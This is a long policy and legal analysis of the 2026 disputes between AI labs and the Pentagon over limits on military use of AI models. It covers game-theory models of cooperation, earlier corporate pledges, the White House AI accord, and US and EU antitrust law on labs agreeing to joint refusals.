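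The department has since tried to avoid ever facing a joint refusal. Defence officials said they wanted the military to avoid depending on "any one single company or set of limitations", according to The Next Web. This policy also reduces what a lab can gain by accepting alone, since no supplier will keep the whole contract for long. But with seven companies on similar terms, a new refusal would affect the department only if several of them joined it.

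Officials also influenced what the labs expected of each other. During the talks, a senior official said the administration was confident that OpenAI and Google would accept "all lawful use". Sources familiar with the talks told Axios that this was far from clear. The official may have believed it, but such a statement gives each lab a reason to doubt that the other would keep a shared limit.

An official acknowledged to Axios that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three labs. In the example, such a public fight lowers p by showing the other labs that the government is unlikely to give in, and it also shows them that a lab refusing alone will lose a lot of money. The July 2025 contracts were worth up to $200 million each, and Anthropic told a court that the sanctions put hundreds of millions of dollars at risk in the near term. If $200 million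 counts as 10, the payoff from Anthropic's lone refusal looked closer to −10 than to −2.

By May, investors valued Anthropic at about $900 billion, up from $380 billion in February, according to The Next Web. Most of that growth probably had nothing to do with the dispute, but it shows that a fast-growing lab could survive refusing alone. OpenAI could not have known this in February, but Google had two months to watch Anthropic survive and signed anyway, so fear of ruin does not fully explain Google's choice.

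The damage to reputation seems to have been too small to deter anyone. OpenAI lost few users and staff, and it could hope for much larger military contracts later. Google's leaders could point out that two rivals had already signed, which fits the assumption that accepting does less harm to a lab's reputation when others have accepted too.

OpenAI's decision suggests that distrust of Anthropic was not the main obstacle to a joint refusal. Amodei had publicly refused the day before OpenAI signed, so OpenAI knew what Anthropic would do. If the two labs had been the only players in an assurance game, OpenAI should have refused too. Its choice makes more sense if signing would do little harm to its reputation, as in the prisoner's dilemma, or if a concession was already unlikely because of xAI. OpenAI would say that it never accepted unrestricted terms, because its safeguards keep its red lines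 in force.

### What makes cooperation between labs easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, studied a similar problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, though they were concerned more with safety work in general than with military contracts. Labs that would all prefer to develop AI carefully might still cut back on testing, because each fears that a less careful rival will release its system first. In their model, each of two labs either cooperates by maintaining an acceptable level of care or defects by letting it drop. Each lab weighs the four possible combinations of choices by how likely it thinks the other is to cooperate.

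From this calculation they derive five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- high trust, meaning that each lab is confident the others will cooperate
- shared upside, meaning that all of them gain a lot if they all cooperate
- low exposure, meaning that a lab loses little if it cooperates and the others do not
- low advantage, meaning that a lab gains little by defecting while the others cooperate
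- shared downside, meaning that all of them suffer if they all defect

Each condition corresponds to a number in the example. Trust is q, the upside is 5p, exposure is the −2 for refusing alone, the advantage is 10 − r, and the downside is the 3 that each lab gets when both accept. The government worsened trust, the upside and exposure by punishing Anthropic and recruiting xAI. The advantage condition probably worsened because the labs were close in ability. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are that close and a small advantage could change their order. The downside was weak from the start because every lab that signed remained in a comfortable position.

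Askell and colleagues find some hope in the fact that companies interact repeatedly. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, a lab that defects faces no retaliation. If the game repeats, its rival can retaliate in the next round, and both can look forward to further cooperation. They note that this can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma resemble an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. They therefore think a single-round model is likely to be too pessimistic.

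Repeated competition for military contracts helps sustain a shared limit only if a lab can see that a rival has defected. The labs could see that OpenAI and xAI had signed, but they could not see the full terms or how the military used the models. The threat of retaliation is also a weaker deterrent if the first contract largely decides who gets the later ones. A supplier whose engineers and software are already inside a classified network has a large advantage, and the department needed seven months to replace Claude.

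The model also assumes that people can tell cooperation from defection. Askell and colleagues admit that cooperation comes in degrees, and that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement. Anthropic's leaders, for example, regarded OpenAI's deal as defection, while OpenAI thought it had found a better way to keep the same limits. Even if the labs had made a formal agreement beforehand, they could have had the same argument about whether OpenAI had broken it.

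Askell and colleagues recommend four ways to make cooperation easier. Companies and others can correct mistaken beliefs about how much the companies' interests conflict, work together on shared research problems, open more of their work to outside scrutiny, and reward high standards or penalise low ones. Correcting mistaken beliefs would have taken little effort in February. Executives at OpenAI and Google privately shared some of Anthropic's concerns, but Google declined to comment, so its rivals had to guess how far Google would go.

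Scrutiny is harder to arrange. Askell and colleagues note that some parties have refused strict rules on lethal autonomous weapons because nobody can reliably monitor whether others comply. Compliance is even harder to monitor on a classified network.

The fourth recommendation partly depends on a government that wants more caution. In most industries, regulation makes carelessness expensive, which helps careful companies compete. But in 2026 the American government was the customer, and it penalised the company whose limits were stricter.

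American chemical companies regulate themselves through a programme called Responsible Care, and nuclear power companies do so through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants. Most observers consider the nuclear institute more successful. Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government body, can monitor the institute's programme and impose real penalties.

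### How earlier pledges fared

Companies have promised before to prevent certain uses of their products. The table compares four such commitments with the accord that the main American AI companies signed in September 2026.

| Commitment | Who took part | Who stayed out | How a breach could come to light | Whether it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, 2018 | Google DeepMind; Elon Musk and Jeff Dean as individuals | OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX | Leaks to journalists; protests by staff | Doubtful for Musk; impossible to confirm for Google DeepMind |
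| Cybersecurity Tech Accord, 2018 | Microsoft, Facebook and 32 other companies at first | Amazon, Apple and Google | Leaks; investigations of cyberattacks | No well-known breach, but little chance of finding one |
| Robot makers' pledge, 2022 | Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four others | Ghost Robotics | Photographs of armed robots | Doubtful for robots that customers modify |
| Refusal to supply executions, from 2011 | Most large drug manufacturers, acting separately | Some compounding pharmacies | Court cases and state records | Mostly, but executions continued |
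| White House accord, 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Microsoft and Amazon | Outside auditors | Too early to tell |

The 2018 weapons pledge is the closest to Anthropic's second red line. Its signatories promised not to develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, or to support anyone else in doing so. More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed when the organisers announced it that July (Conn, 2018, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*). The organisers defined the weapons as ones that identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision. This definition excluded drones under human control and systems that only shoot down other weapons.

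Most signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* gave up nothing by signing it. The organisations listed include universities, peace groups and an order of Franciscan sisters, few of which could have built a weapon. Google DeepMind could have, but Google as a whole is not on the list. Most of the companies that would later supply the Pentagon's classified networks never joined, so the pledge would have deprived the military of little even if every signatory had kept it.

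Musk signed the pledge as an individual. In February 2026, Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* reported that SpaceX and xAI had entered the secretive drone swarm contest that Google left the same month. Tangermann's *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms* contrasts this with Musk's promise and adds that the drones were not only for reconnaissance. Bloomberg's sources said that how people and machines interacted would directly affect how lethal the drones were.

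It is debatable whether this broke the pledge. A person would give the swarm its orders, and the pledge allows weapons if a person also decides on each killing. But Musk had promised not to support developing weapons without that decision, and his companies were bidding to help build a system that might come close to being one. The public found out only because insiders talked to a reporter. Nobody had the job of investigating, and Musk faced no penalty that the signatories had agreed on.

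Google DeepMind's record is harder to judge. Google's exit from the drone contest fits the pledge, and no public evidence shows that Gemini has run a fully autonomous weapon. But the safety clauses in its April agreement do not bind the Pentagon, according to legal experts in The Decoder, so Google cannot show that Gemini will not be used in such weapons.

Inside Google, Turner tried to hold Dean to what he had signed, as he describes in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. He also approached Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who had signed the pledge and campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade. According to Turner, Russell agreed on stage to press his organisation for a statement supporting AI companies against government coercion, and promised a poll of its members. Turner writes that neither the statement nor the poll appeared.

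The pledge's organisers always wanted it to lead to laws, and its text says the signatories were holding themselves to a high standard because such laws did not exist. When Hegseth issued his ultimatum nearly eight years later, the Future of Life Institute's president, Max Tegmark, said people's safety and rights should not depend on "a company's internal policy". He asked lawmakers to put the red lines into law.

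The Cybersecurity Tech Accord had stronger commercial members, who promised not to help governments launch cyberattacks against innocent citizens and businesses. But they could still sell ordinary software and cloud services to armed forces, and the word "innocent" left them room to help with attacks on other targets. Few of them had much business to lose by keeping the promise. A government that got a signatory's help with an attack would keep it secret, so the lack of known breaches is weak evidence that the companies resisted any pressure.

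Physical products are easier to monitor. In October 2022, six robot makers promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They said they would review customers' plans where possible, but they did not object to existing technology that governments use for defence. Ghost Robotics, which sold robots to the US military, did not join the pledge. A year earlier, another company had displayed a Ghost Robotics robot dog fitted with a rifle. A military could therefore still get an armed robot.

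In 2024, Chinese troops exercising in Cambodia displayed gun-carrying robot dogs that looked like models made by Unitree, one of the six companies that had made the pledge. Unitree said that it did not sell to the Chinese military. That may be true even if the robots were Unitree's, since anyone can buy one through a dealer and attach a gun. The footage showed the forbidden use but not whether Unitree had broken its word. If an AI lab's model reached a weapon through a contractor, the lab could similarly say that it had not sold to the military, and there would usually be no footage of the model in use.

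Drug makers have kept the firmest limit of the four. In 2011, Hospira stopped making sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic used in lethal injections, after Italian authorities asked for a guarantee that none from its factory in Italy would reach American executioners. Lundbeck, a Danish company, restricted distribution of another drug, pentobarbital, to keep it from prisons. The European Union tightened its export controls later that year. By the time Pfizer imposed its own restrictions in 2016, more than 20 manufacturers had imposed similar ones.

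In the terms of the example, these companies faced almost no dilemma. Executions use tiny amounts of a drug that hospitals buy in bulk, so a manufacturer that supplied the drug for executions would gain almost nothing and would risk its reputation and possibly its European business. Each company had reason to refuse even if its competitors agreed to supply the drug. The state governments that wanted the drugs also had little power to punish a multinational manufacturer.

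Drug makers that opposed the use of their products in executions could sometimes enforce that limit. In 2018 a judge in Nevada halted an execution after Alvogen argued that the state had bought its sedative by improper means. Alvogen could sue in time because the state had disclosed which drugs it would use. The Pentagon gives no such notice before it uses an AI model on a classified network.

Even so, the states kept executing people. Some bought drugs from compounding pharmacies, which mix small batches to order, and passed laws to hide the suppliers' identities. Alabama began using nitrogen gas in 2024. The manufacturers' refusal delayed many executions and kept their products out of most later ones, but it could not stop states that were willing to look for substitutes.

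### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI), a safety agreement with President Trump. They included Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms, and xAI, which had been the first to accept them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei said it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

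*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord calls for. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for behaviour such as unintentionally hacking into systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor should check it again, and a committee of independent directors should oversee the whole process. None of these layers limits what a military customer may do with a model.

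The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though its measures may later become law. In early December the administration and the companies added deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of the year, and minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. No deadline has passed yet, so it is too early to know whether the companies will keep their promises.

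Rival labs agreed to the accord because the government wanted them to, and because no company loses a contract by complying. Refusing to sign would also have made a lab look reckless in front of the president. Limits on military use reverse these incentives, since the government would oppose them and a company could lose contracts by keeping them. The accord is therefore weak evidence that the same companies would keep a shared limit under pressure from the Pentagon.

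The accord's outside auditors are more relevant. If every lab had an auditor with security clearance and the government let those auditors inspect military use, each lab could learn whether its rivals were keeping a shared limit. The accord does not provide for this. As Mascellino describes it, the auditors report to a committee of each company's own board. A rival would not necessarily hear of a breach, so the audits would do little to build trust between the labs. Regular meetings might do more, if competition law lets the companies use them to discuss a customer's terms.

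### Models that no supplier can restrict

Even a limit shared by every American lab would not cover open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone can run the model or retrain it to remove its refusals. The developer cannot take the weights back after publishing them.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* concludes that open weights suit a government better than a supplier's service because a supplier cannot withdraw them. It argues that open models had matched closed ones on most tasks by early 2026. Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that matched or beat OpenAI's o1 at reasoning and reportedly cost under $6 million to train.

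The Pentagon's behaviour suggests that this overstates how easily open models can replace the best closed ones. Although the department already had dozens of open-weight models, it replaced Claude mainly with other companies' closed ones. The paper notes that the leading open reasoning models came mostly from China, and American commanders may be unwilling to plan secret operations with a Chinese model, even one that runs entirely on their own machines.

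Open models can still weaken a joint refusal even if they are worse than the closed ones, as long as the government would rather use them than give in. If open models reduced the chance of a concession from 0.8 to 0.5 in the example, each lab could expect 2.5 from joint refusal and 3 from accepting, so both would accept. Labs also help to create this alternative by publishing model weights. Meta and OpenAI have both done so for some of their models, and no later agreement can bring those models under a shared limit.

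The problem is worse for the two uses that Anthropic refused than for military work in general. An agency matching phone locations with home addresses needs reliable software and a lot of data more than the most capable model. A weapon that must work when an enemy jams its connection needs a small model on board, which an open-weight developer can supply as well as a frontier lab can. Such a weapon might be unreliable, as Amodei fears, but the military could build it without his permission.

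The frontier labs' best models are hardest to replace in complex analysis and planning, and all of the labs are willing to support most of that work. To gain leverage over the two forbidden uses, they would therefore have to threaten to withhold work they consider legitimate. Anthropic in effect accepted this when it gave up its contract, but it had also promised to keep Claude running until the department found a replacement.

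## Whether competition law lets labs agree on limits

The labs could set common limits on military use by agreeing to refuse the Pentagon's terms, adopting the same limits separately, publishing an industry standard, or jointly asking Congress for a law. Agreeing to refuse would put the most pressure on the Pentagon, but it is also the most likely to break American competition law.

### How courts judge agreements between competitors

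Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". It does not apply to a company that acts alone, so it did not cover Anthropic's refusal in February.

Courts condemn some agreements without asking what effect they had. Lawyers call these illegal per se, and the standard example is price fixing between competitors. The companies cannot defend themselves by showing good motives or little market power. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", and the choice of test often decides the case. Under the rule of reason, the challenger must show that the agreement harmed competition. The companies may show that it also helped competition, for example by making a new product possible, and the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

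A joint refusal to sell to the Pentagon looks like a group boycott, because competing suppliers would withhold a product until their customer accepted terms they had agreed on together. The Justice Department can bring criminal charges under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Anyone injured by a violation can also sue for three times their losses. This includes the federal government when it is the buyer, so it could sue the labs for triple what the Pentagon lost by replacing them.

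### The lawyers who stopped taking cases

The closest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). The city of Washington, D.C., paid private lawyers to defend people too poor to hire their own. More than 1,200 lawyers had registered, but only about 100 took cases regularly, according to the study guide Quimbee. In 1983 they earned $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. After failing to get a raise, the regulars agreed to take no new cases from a set date and publicised their cause in the press. The boycott severely disrupted the criminal courts, and the city raised the rate to $35. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, then filed a complaint against the lawyers.

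A federal appeals court called the boycott a "classic restraint of trade" but set aside the FTC's order because the lawyers had also meant to send the public a political message. The Supreme Court reversed. All nine justices agreed that the boycott was neither clearly outside the Sherman Act nor automatically protected as free speech. The lawyers' desire for favourable legislation made no difference, and the Court declined to judge the "social utility or political wisdom" of their agreement.

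Six justices also held that the boycott was illegal per se, so the FTC did not have to prove that the lawyers had market power. They reasoned that every price-fixing arrangement among competitors poses some threat to the free market. Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, objected to applying the per se rule to the lawyers' boycott, and Justice Blackmun wrote a separate partial dissent.

Like these lawyers, the labs are few in number, would face a single government buyer, and would have a cause that many people sympathise with. But the lawyers wanted more money, and the Justice Department described their action to the Court as a "naked price-fixing boycott". Labs that refused to allow mass surveillance would not be asking for a higher price, and they might lose revenue.

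In *Catalano v. Target Sales* (1980), the Supreme Court held that an agreement among beer wholesalers to stop giving retailers short-term credit was illegal per se. The government could argue that a usage restriction is likewise a term of sale on which suppliers should compete. The labs would answer that credit is part of the price and a ban on using their models for surveillance is not.

The labs could also cite *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), in which dentists had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers. The Supreme Court declined to treat this as illegal per se because it had generally reserved that rule for boycotts meant to stop suppliers or customers from dealing with a competitor. The labs would not be trying to exclude a rival, so a court might well apply the rule of reason to their agreement. They could then defend the agreement, although the dentists lost under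 that rule.

### Why safety is a weak defence

The dentists had argued that insurers might misuse X-rays and harm patients. Engineers had made a similar argument before the U.S. Supreme Court in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Their society's code of ethics barred members from submitting competitive bids, and the society argued that price competition would lead to inferior work and endanger the public.

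The Court struck down the rule without deciding whether bidding was dangerous. It reasoned that Congress had chosen competition, so companies could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. It added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". The First Amendment Encyclopedia notes that freedom of speech and association did not protect the rule either.

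This ruling is a serious obstacle to an agreement on Anthropic's two red lines. If the labs argued that competition for Pentagon contracts would put unreliable models into weapons, they would be repeating the engineers' argument. The surveillance limit would be even harder to defend, since Amodei's main objection is that the technology works well and threatens democracy. Even a judge who shared that concern might be unable to count protecting democracy as a benefit to competition.

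The labs' best answer would be that common limits help the market, perhaps because customers buy more AI when they trust its makers. They would need evidence, and the government would reply that each lab could earn that trust by setting its own limits.

### When a boycott is political speech

The Supreme Court did protect a boycott in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, had stopped buying from white merchants in 1966 after local leaders rejected demands that included desegregation and the hiring of Black police officers. The merchants sued, and a state court awarded them more than $1 million. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects a nonviolent boycott meant to bring about political change.

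Labs that refused to support domestic surveillance could also say they wanted to change government policy and defend constitutional rights. But the residents of Claiborne County were not competing businesses. In the Trial Lawyers case, the Court stressed that those residents had sought only equal treatment and no special advantage, whereas the lawyers stood to profit.

The labs fall somewhere between the two groups. They would give up sales, but an agreement would also benefit them commercially by protecting each from losing business to a less strict rival. Anthropic has told a court that its reputation for safety is critical to its growth, and an opponent would quote that. Neither precedent settles what happens when competitors refuse to sell for mainly political reasons. A lab would take a large risk by relying on Claiborne.

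### Four ways to coordinate

| Form | Likely legal treatment | What would add to the risk | Pressure on the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed refusal | Probably illegal, possibly per se | Any demand about price | High, if every capable lab joins |
| Separate adoption of the same limits | Lawful | Assurances exchanged between labs | Low while one rival will supply |
| Published industry standard | Usually judged by its effects | A duty to refuse customers, or a process that a few companies control | Low unless the Pentagon adopts the standard |
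| Joint request for legislation | Protected, even if the law would reduce competition | A joint refusal to supply until Congress acts | None until Congress acts |

The safest way for labs to cooperate on limits is to ask jointly for legislation. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railway companies had campaigned together for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors from jointly asking the government to act, even if they hope to damage a rival. Labs could therefore draft a bill together to prohibit fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and campaign for it publicly.

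The labs could not jointly refuse to supply the Pentagon to get the bill passed. The Supreme Court denied the trial lawyers the protection it had given the railways in Noerr because the lawyers restrained trade themselves to get a law, whereas the railways asked for a law that would restrain trade.

It is less clear whether competition law would let labs jointly lobby the Pentagon about its contracts. In a 1970 case about swimming pool specifications, the federal appeals court in Boston held that the law's protection for lobbying did not cover companies trying to influence public bodies as buyers. The appeals court that covers California rejected that exception in 1982. Labs could avoid the problem by asking Congress for a statute instead.

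Adopting limits separately is nearly as safe, and it can immediately restrict what a supplier provides. Discussing the engineers' case in *The United States Supreme Court Decision*, Quinn (1980) told surveyors and mapmakers that the engineers' society could no longer stop its members from bidding, but that no member had to bid. Likewise, each lab may refuse the Pentagon for its own reasons, and similar decisions do not amount to an agreement.

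A court can still infer an agreement from circumstances, including conduct that would make little sense for a company unless its rivals did the same. If four labs gave up valuable contracts in the same week, a prosecutor could argue that none would have done so without assurances from the others. Anthropic was in a safer position because it refused the government's terms after xAI had accepted them. A lab that wanted to follow Anthropic would be wise to decide alone, record its own reasons and not ask rivals what they planned to do. But whether a shared limit would hold depends largely on what each lab expects of the others, and competition law discourages the conversations in which they could find out.

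The labs could set common expectations more openly through a published standard. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to technical standards, because standards help products work together and let buyers compare quality. For instance, the labs and outside experts could publish a test of how often a model misidentifies targets, and each lab could decide for itself whether to sell a model that failed. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, has asked regulators for clearer guidance on standards and safety testing, which it believes are often good for competition.

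Antitrust risk also depends on how a standard is adopted. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a standards body and vote against plastic pipe. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying, even though many governments copied the body's code into law. An AI standard would therefore be legally safer if smaller developers, customers and independent experts could vote on it.

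A standard that required its members to refuse certain customers would amount to an agreement to refuse them. The engineers' ban on bidding, for example, was part of a published code of ethics. A standard also suits the weapons limit better than the surveillance limit, because laboratory tests can measure a model's error rate but cannot settle whether a government should track protesters.

### The lawsuit over an AI slowdown

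A dispute in September 2026 raised many of these questions, although it concerned the speed of AI development, not military customers. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging labs to cooperate in slowing AI development so that safety measures could improve. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with his proposals the same day.

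Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the merged company that owns xAI's models. They argue that an agreement to slow down would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. In the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, they are seeking triple damages and an injunction.

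According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It cites no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The alleged offer is Amodei's essay, and the alleged acceptance is his rivals' replies. The confirmation came from OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

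The first two parts of this theory look weak. Executives can agree that the industry should slow down without promising to slow down themselves, and much of what they said called for government action, which the Noerr doctrine protects. Lehane's statement could matter more, depending on what the companies were working on. Joint testing would be much easier to defend than a shared schedule for releasing models.

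The plaintiffs accept that a lab may slow down by itself and that labs may jointly ask for regulation or an exemption. They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). By the same reasoning, labs could each set their own limits on military use and lobby together, but they could not agree with each other to refuse it.

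The complaint also cites a July statement, signed by senior employees of several labs, about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The February letter from Google and OpenAI staff went further and asked the two companies' leaders to stand together against the Pentagon. If both companies had then refused the Pentagon, the letter could have become evidence against them, though it would not have proved an agreement, because the leaders did not write it.

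### Whether the labs need a waiver

Amodei anticipated the legal problem. He wrote that it would help if the government mediated "or at least enabled" talks between labs, and that officials would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. The complaint cites Amodei's statement as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

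Both men could be right, because they may have had different activities in mind. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Amodei had more reason to want protection for talks about pace, because an agreement to delay products limits what labs sell, while sharing a method for detecting dangerous behaviour seldom does.

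Others think that legal uncertainty already deters useful work. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of enforcement may discourage joint testing and information sharing even when they are clearly beneficial. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a 2025 joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only models already on sale, and relays Lawfare's suggestion that competition law may have made the labs reluctant to include unreleased ones. That is plausible, but labs also have commercial reasons to hide unreleased models from each other.

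Officials were sceptical of the request. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption, because together these could protect them from new competitors. Ferguson said this was his personal opinion. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Law360) reports that the administration later used similar language about a request it considered broad. Congress had shown some support. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). According to the lawsuit, Congress never enacted an exemption.

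In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked competition experts whether labs that coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons need special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from regulators. Several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One added that the department would have to reply promptly.

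The experts disagreed about whether ordinary law could take safety into account. One thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another objected that this would encourage regulators to weigh lost competition against benefits unrelated to competition, which the engineers' case arguably forbids. The objection fits the precedent better if the labs agree to offer less, but the rule of reason works for cooperation that improves a product without restricting sales.

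Even the waiver Amodei wanted would probably not have covered military limits, because he asked for protection for safety conversations, and an agreement to refuse a customer is much more than a conversation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute similarly asks for safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity in *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*. Regulators could grant this request in full without allowing the labs to jointly boycott the Pentagon.

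### Project Glasswing

Anthropic was already part of a large collaboration that raised competition concerns. After its model Claude Mythos found thousands of security flaws in widely used software, the company withheld the model from the public. It gave access to Project Glasswing, a consortium of more than 40 companies, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. The members include Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike.

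Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition, that the consortium could violate Section 1. Google can secure its browser while companies with competing products wait, and smaller security firms lack a tool that CrowdStrike has. Singh thinks a court could treat excluding outsiders as a joint refusal to deal. Members also exchange technical information in private, which could help them coordinate in other ways.

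That last argument is weaker if Anthropic alone decides who gets its model, because a single supplier is usually free to choose its customers. It would be stronger if members helped decide whom to exclude. The concern about information is more convincing, because it applies no matter how Anthropic chose the members.

Singh recommends that Anthropic ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which could limit what members share and how long they keep exclusive access. The department issued several such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic so that medical suppliers could work together. A letter does not prevent a later lawsuit, but it makes a government lawsuit much less likely.

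Glasswing has a better safety justification than an agreed refusal to serve the Pentagon would, because its members produce something useful that none had before, and restricting access to the model might be needed to keep it from attackers. But Glasswing may disadvantage competitors, which the refusal would not. The same labs could therefore face different legal objections to two projects they describe as safety measures.

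### Agreements that the government sponsors

Congress has created one way for competitors to cooperate on national defence. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, lets the government sponsor "voluntary agreements" between companies. Officials must first find that something may directly threaten national defence or preparations for it. The Attorney General must then find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. Federal officials supervise the companies' meetings. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a legal defence if someone sues them under competition law.

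The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. An administration could probably use the same power to let labs share information about attacks on their models.

This power is of little help in limiting military use, because the government would have to approve an agreement between the labs to refuse its own demands. The Act exists to help the country obtain what its defence requires, and Hegseth considered unrestricted access to AI one of those requirements. Another agency could in theory sponsor an agreement over the Pentagon's objection, but both answer to the president. The power would become useful if a later administration wanted the same limits as the labs, though that administration could also write them into its contracts.

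Informal encouragement does not provide the same protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme to raise prices. The labs would therefore risk violating competition law if they used their regular meetings under the White House accord to agree on what they will refuse the Pentagon.

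### How European law differs

Article 101 of the European Union's main treaty also forbids agreements that restrict competition, but has a written exception. Companies may keep a restriction if it improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, is indispensable to that benefit, and leaves enough competition in the market.

The EU's highest court has also been more willing than the US Supreme Court to accept professional ethics as a reason for restricting competition. In *Wouters* (2002), it upheld a Dutch rule that stopped lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants, because the bar could reasonably consider the rule necessary for the proper practice of law. The US Supreme Court had rejected a comparable argument from engineers. However, in 2023 the European court held that this reasoning does not cover agreements whose object is to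 restrict competition. A joint refusal to supply a defence ministry might be such an agreement, so European labs would have better arguments than American labs but could still lose.

### The case for forbidding such agreements

A shared refusal would give a few companies power over an elected government, and they could use it for bad causes as easily as for good ones. Labs that refused to help with surveillance this year could later refuse to work for an administration that proposed to tax or regulate them. A court would have to decide which boycotts served the public, and judges have no obvious authority to do so. In Trial Lawyers, the Supreme Court avoided that problem by declining to judge the merits of the lawyers' cause, although many people thought the lawyers deserved a raise.

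Companies can also use safety as an excuse to limit competition. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the labs' request for an exemption "a ruse". One of the Chamber's experts said industries have a long history of setting standards that harmed competition in the name of safety.

An agreement could also weaken limits. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond what the law required. Labs negotiating a common military policy would be under pressure to settle on limits that the least cautious lab would accept, and the stricter labs might then stop going beyond those limits. Competition allowed Anthropic to keep limits that xAI did not want.

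Supporters of joint refusal can reply that the Pentagon is not an ordinary customer. It demanded the same terms from every lab and punished the one that refused, while the law prevented the labs from responding together. The imbalance is real, but the private lawyers in the Trial Lawyers case also faced a single government buyer and lost in court. Labs that want a limit binding all of them can lawfully join in asking Congress for one, and they have less excuse for not doing that than for not boycotting the Pentagon.

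## What the courts and Congress have said about company limits

Until Congress passes a law that binds every lab, each lab must decide alone whether to refuse the Pentagon's terms. The courts influence that decision by ruling on how far the government may punish a refusal. Congress and federal agencies could make this decision for the labs, either by limiting what the military may do with AI or by requiring every supplier to accept the same terms.

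### Two statutes and two lawsuits

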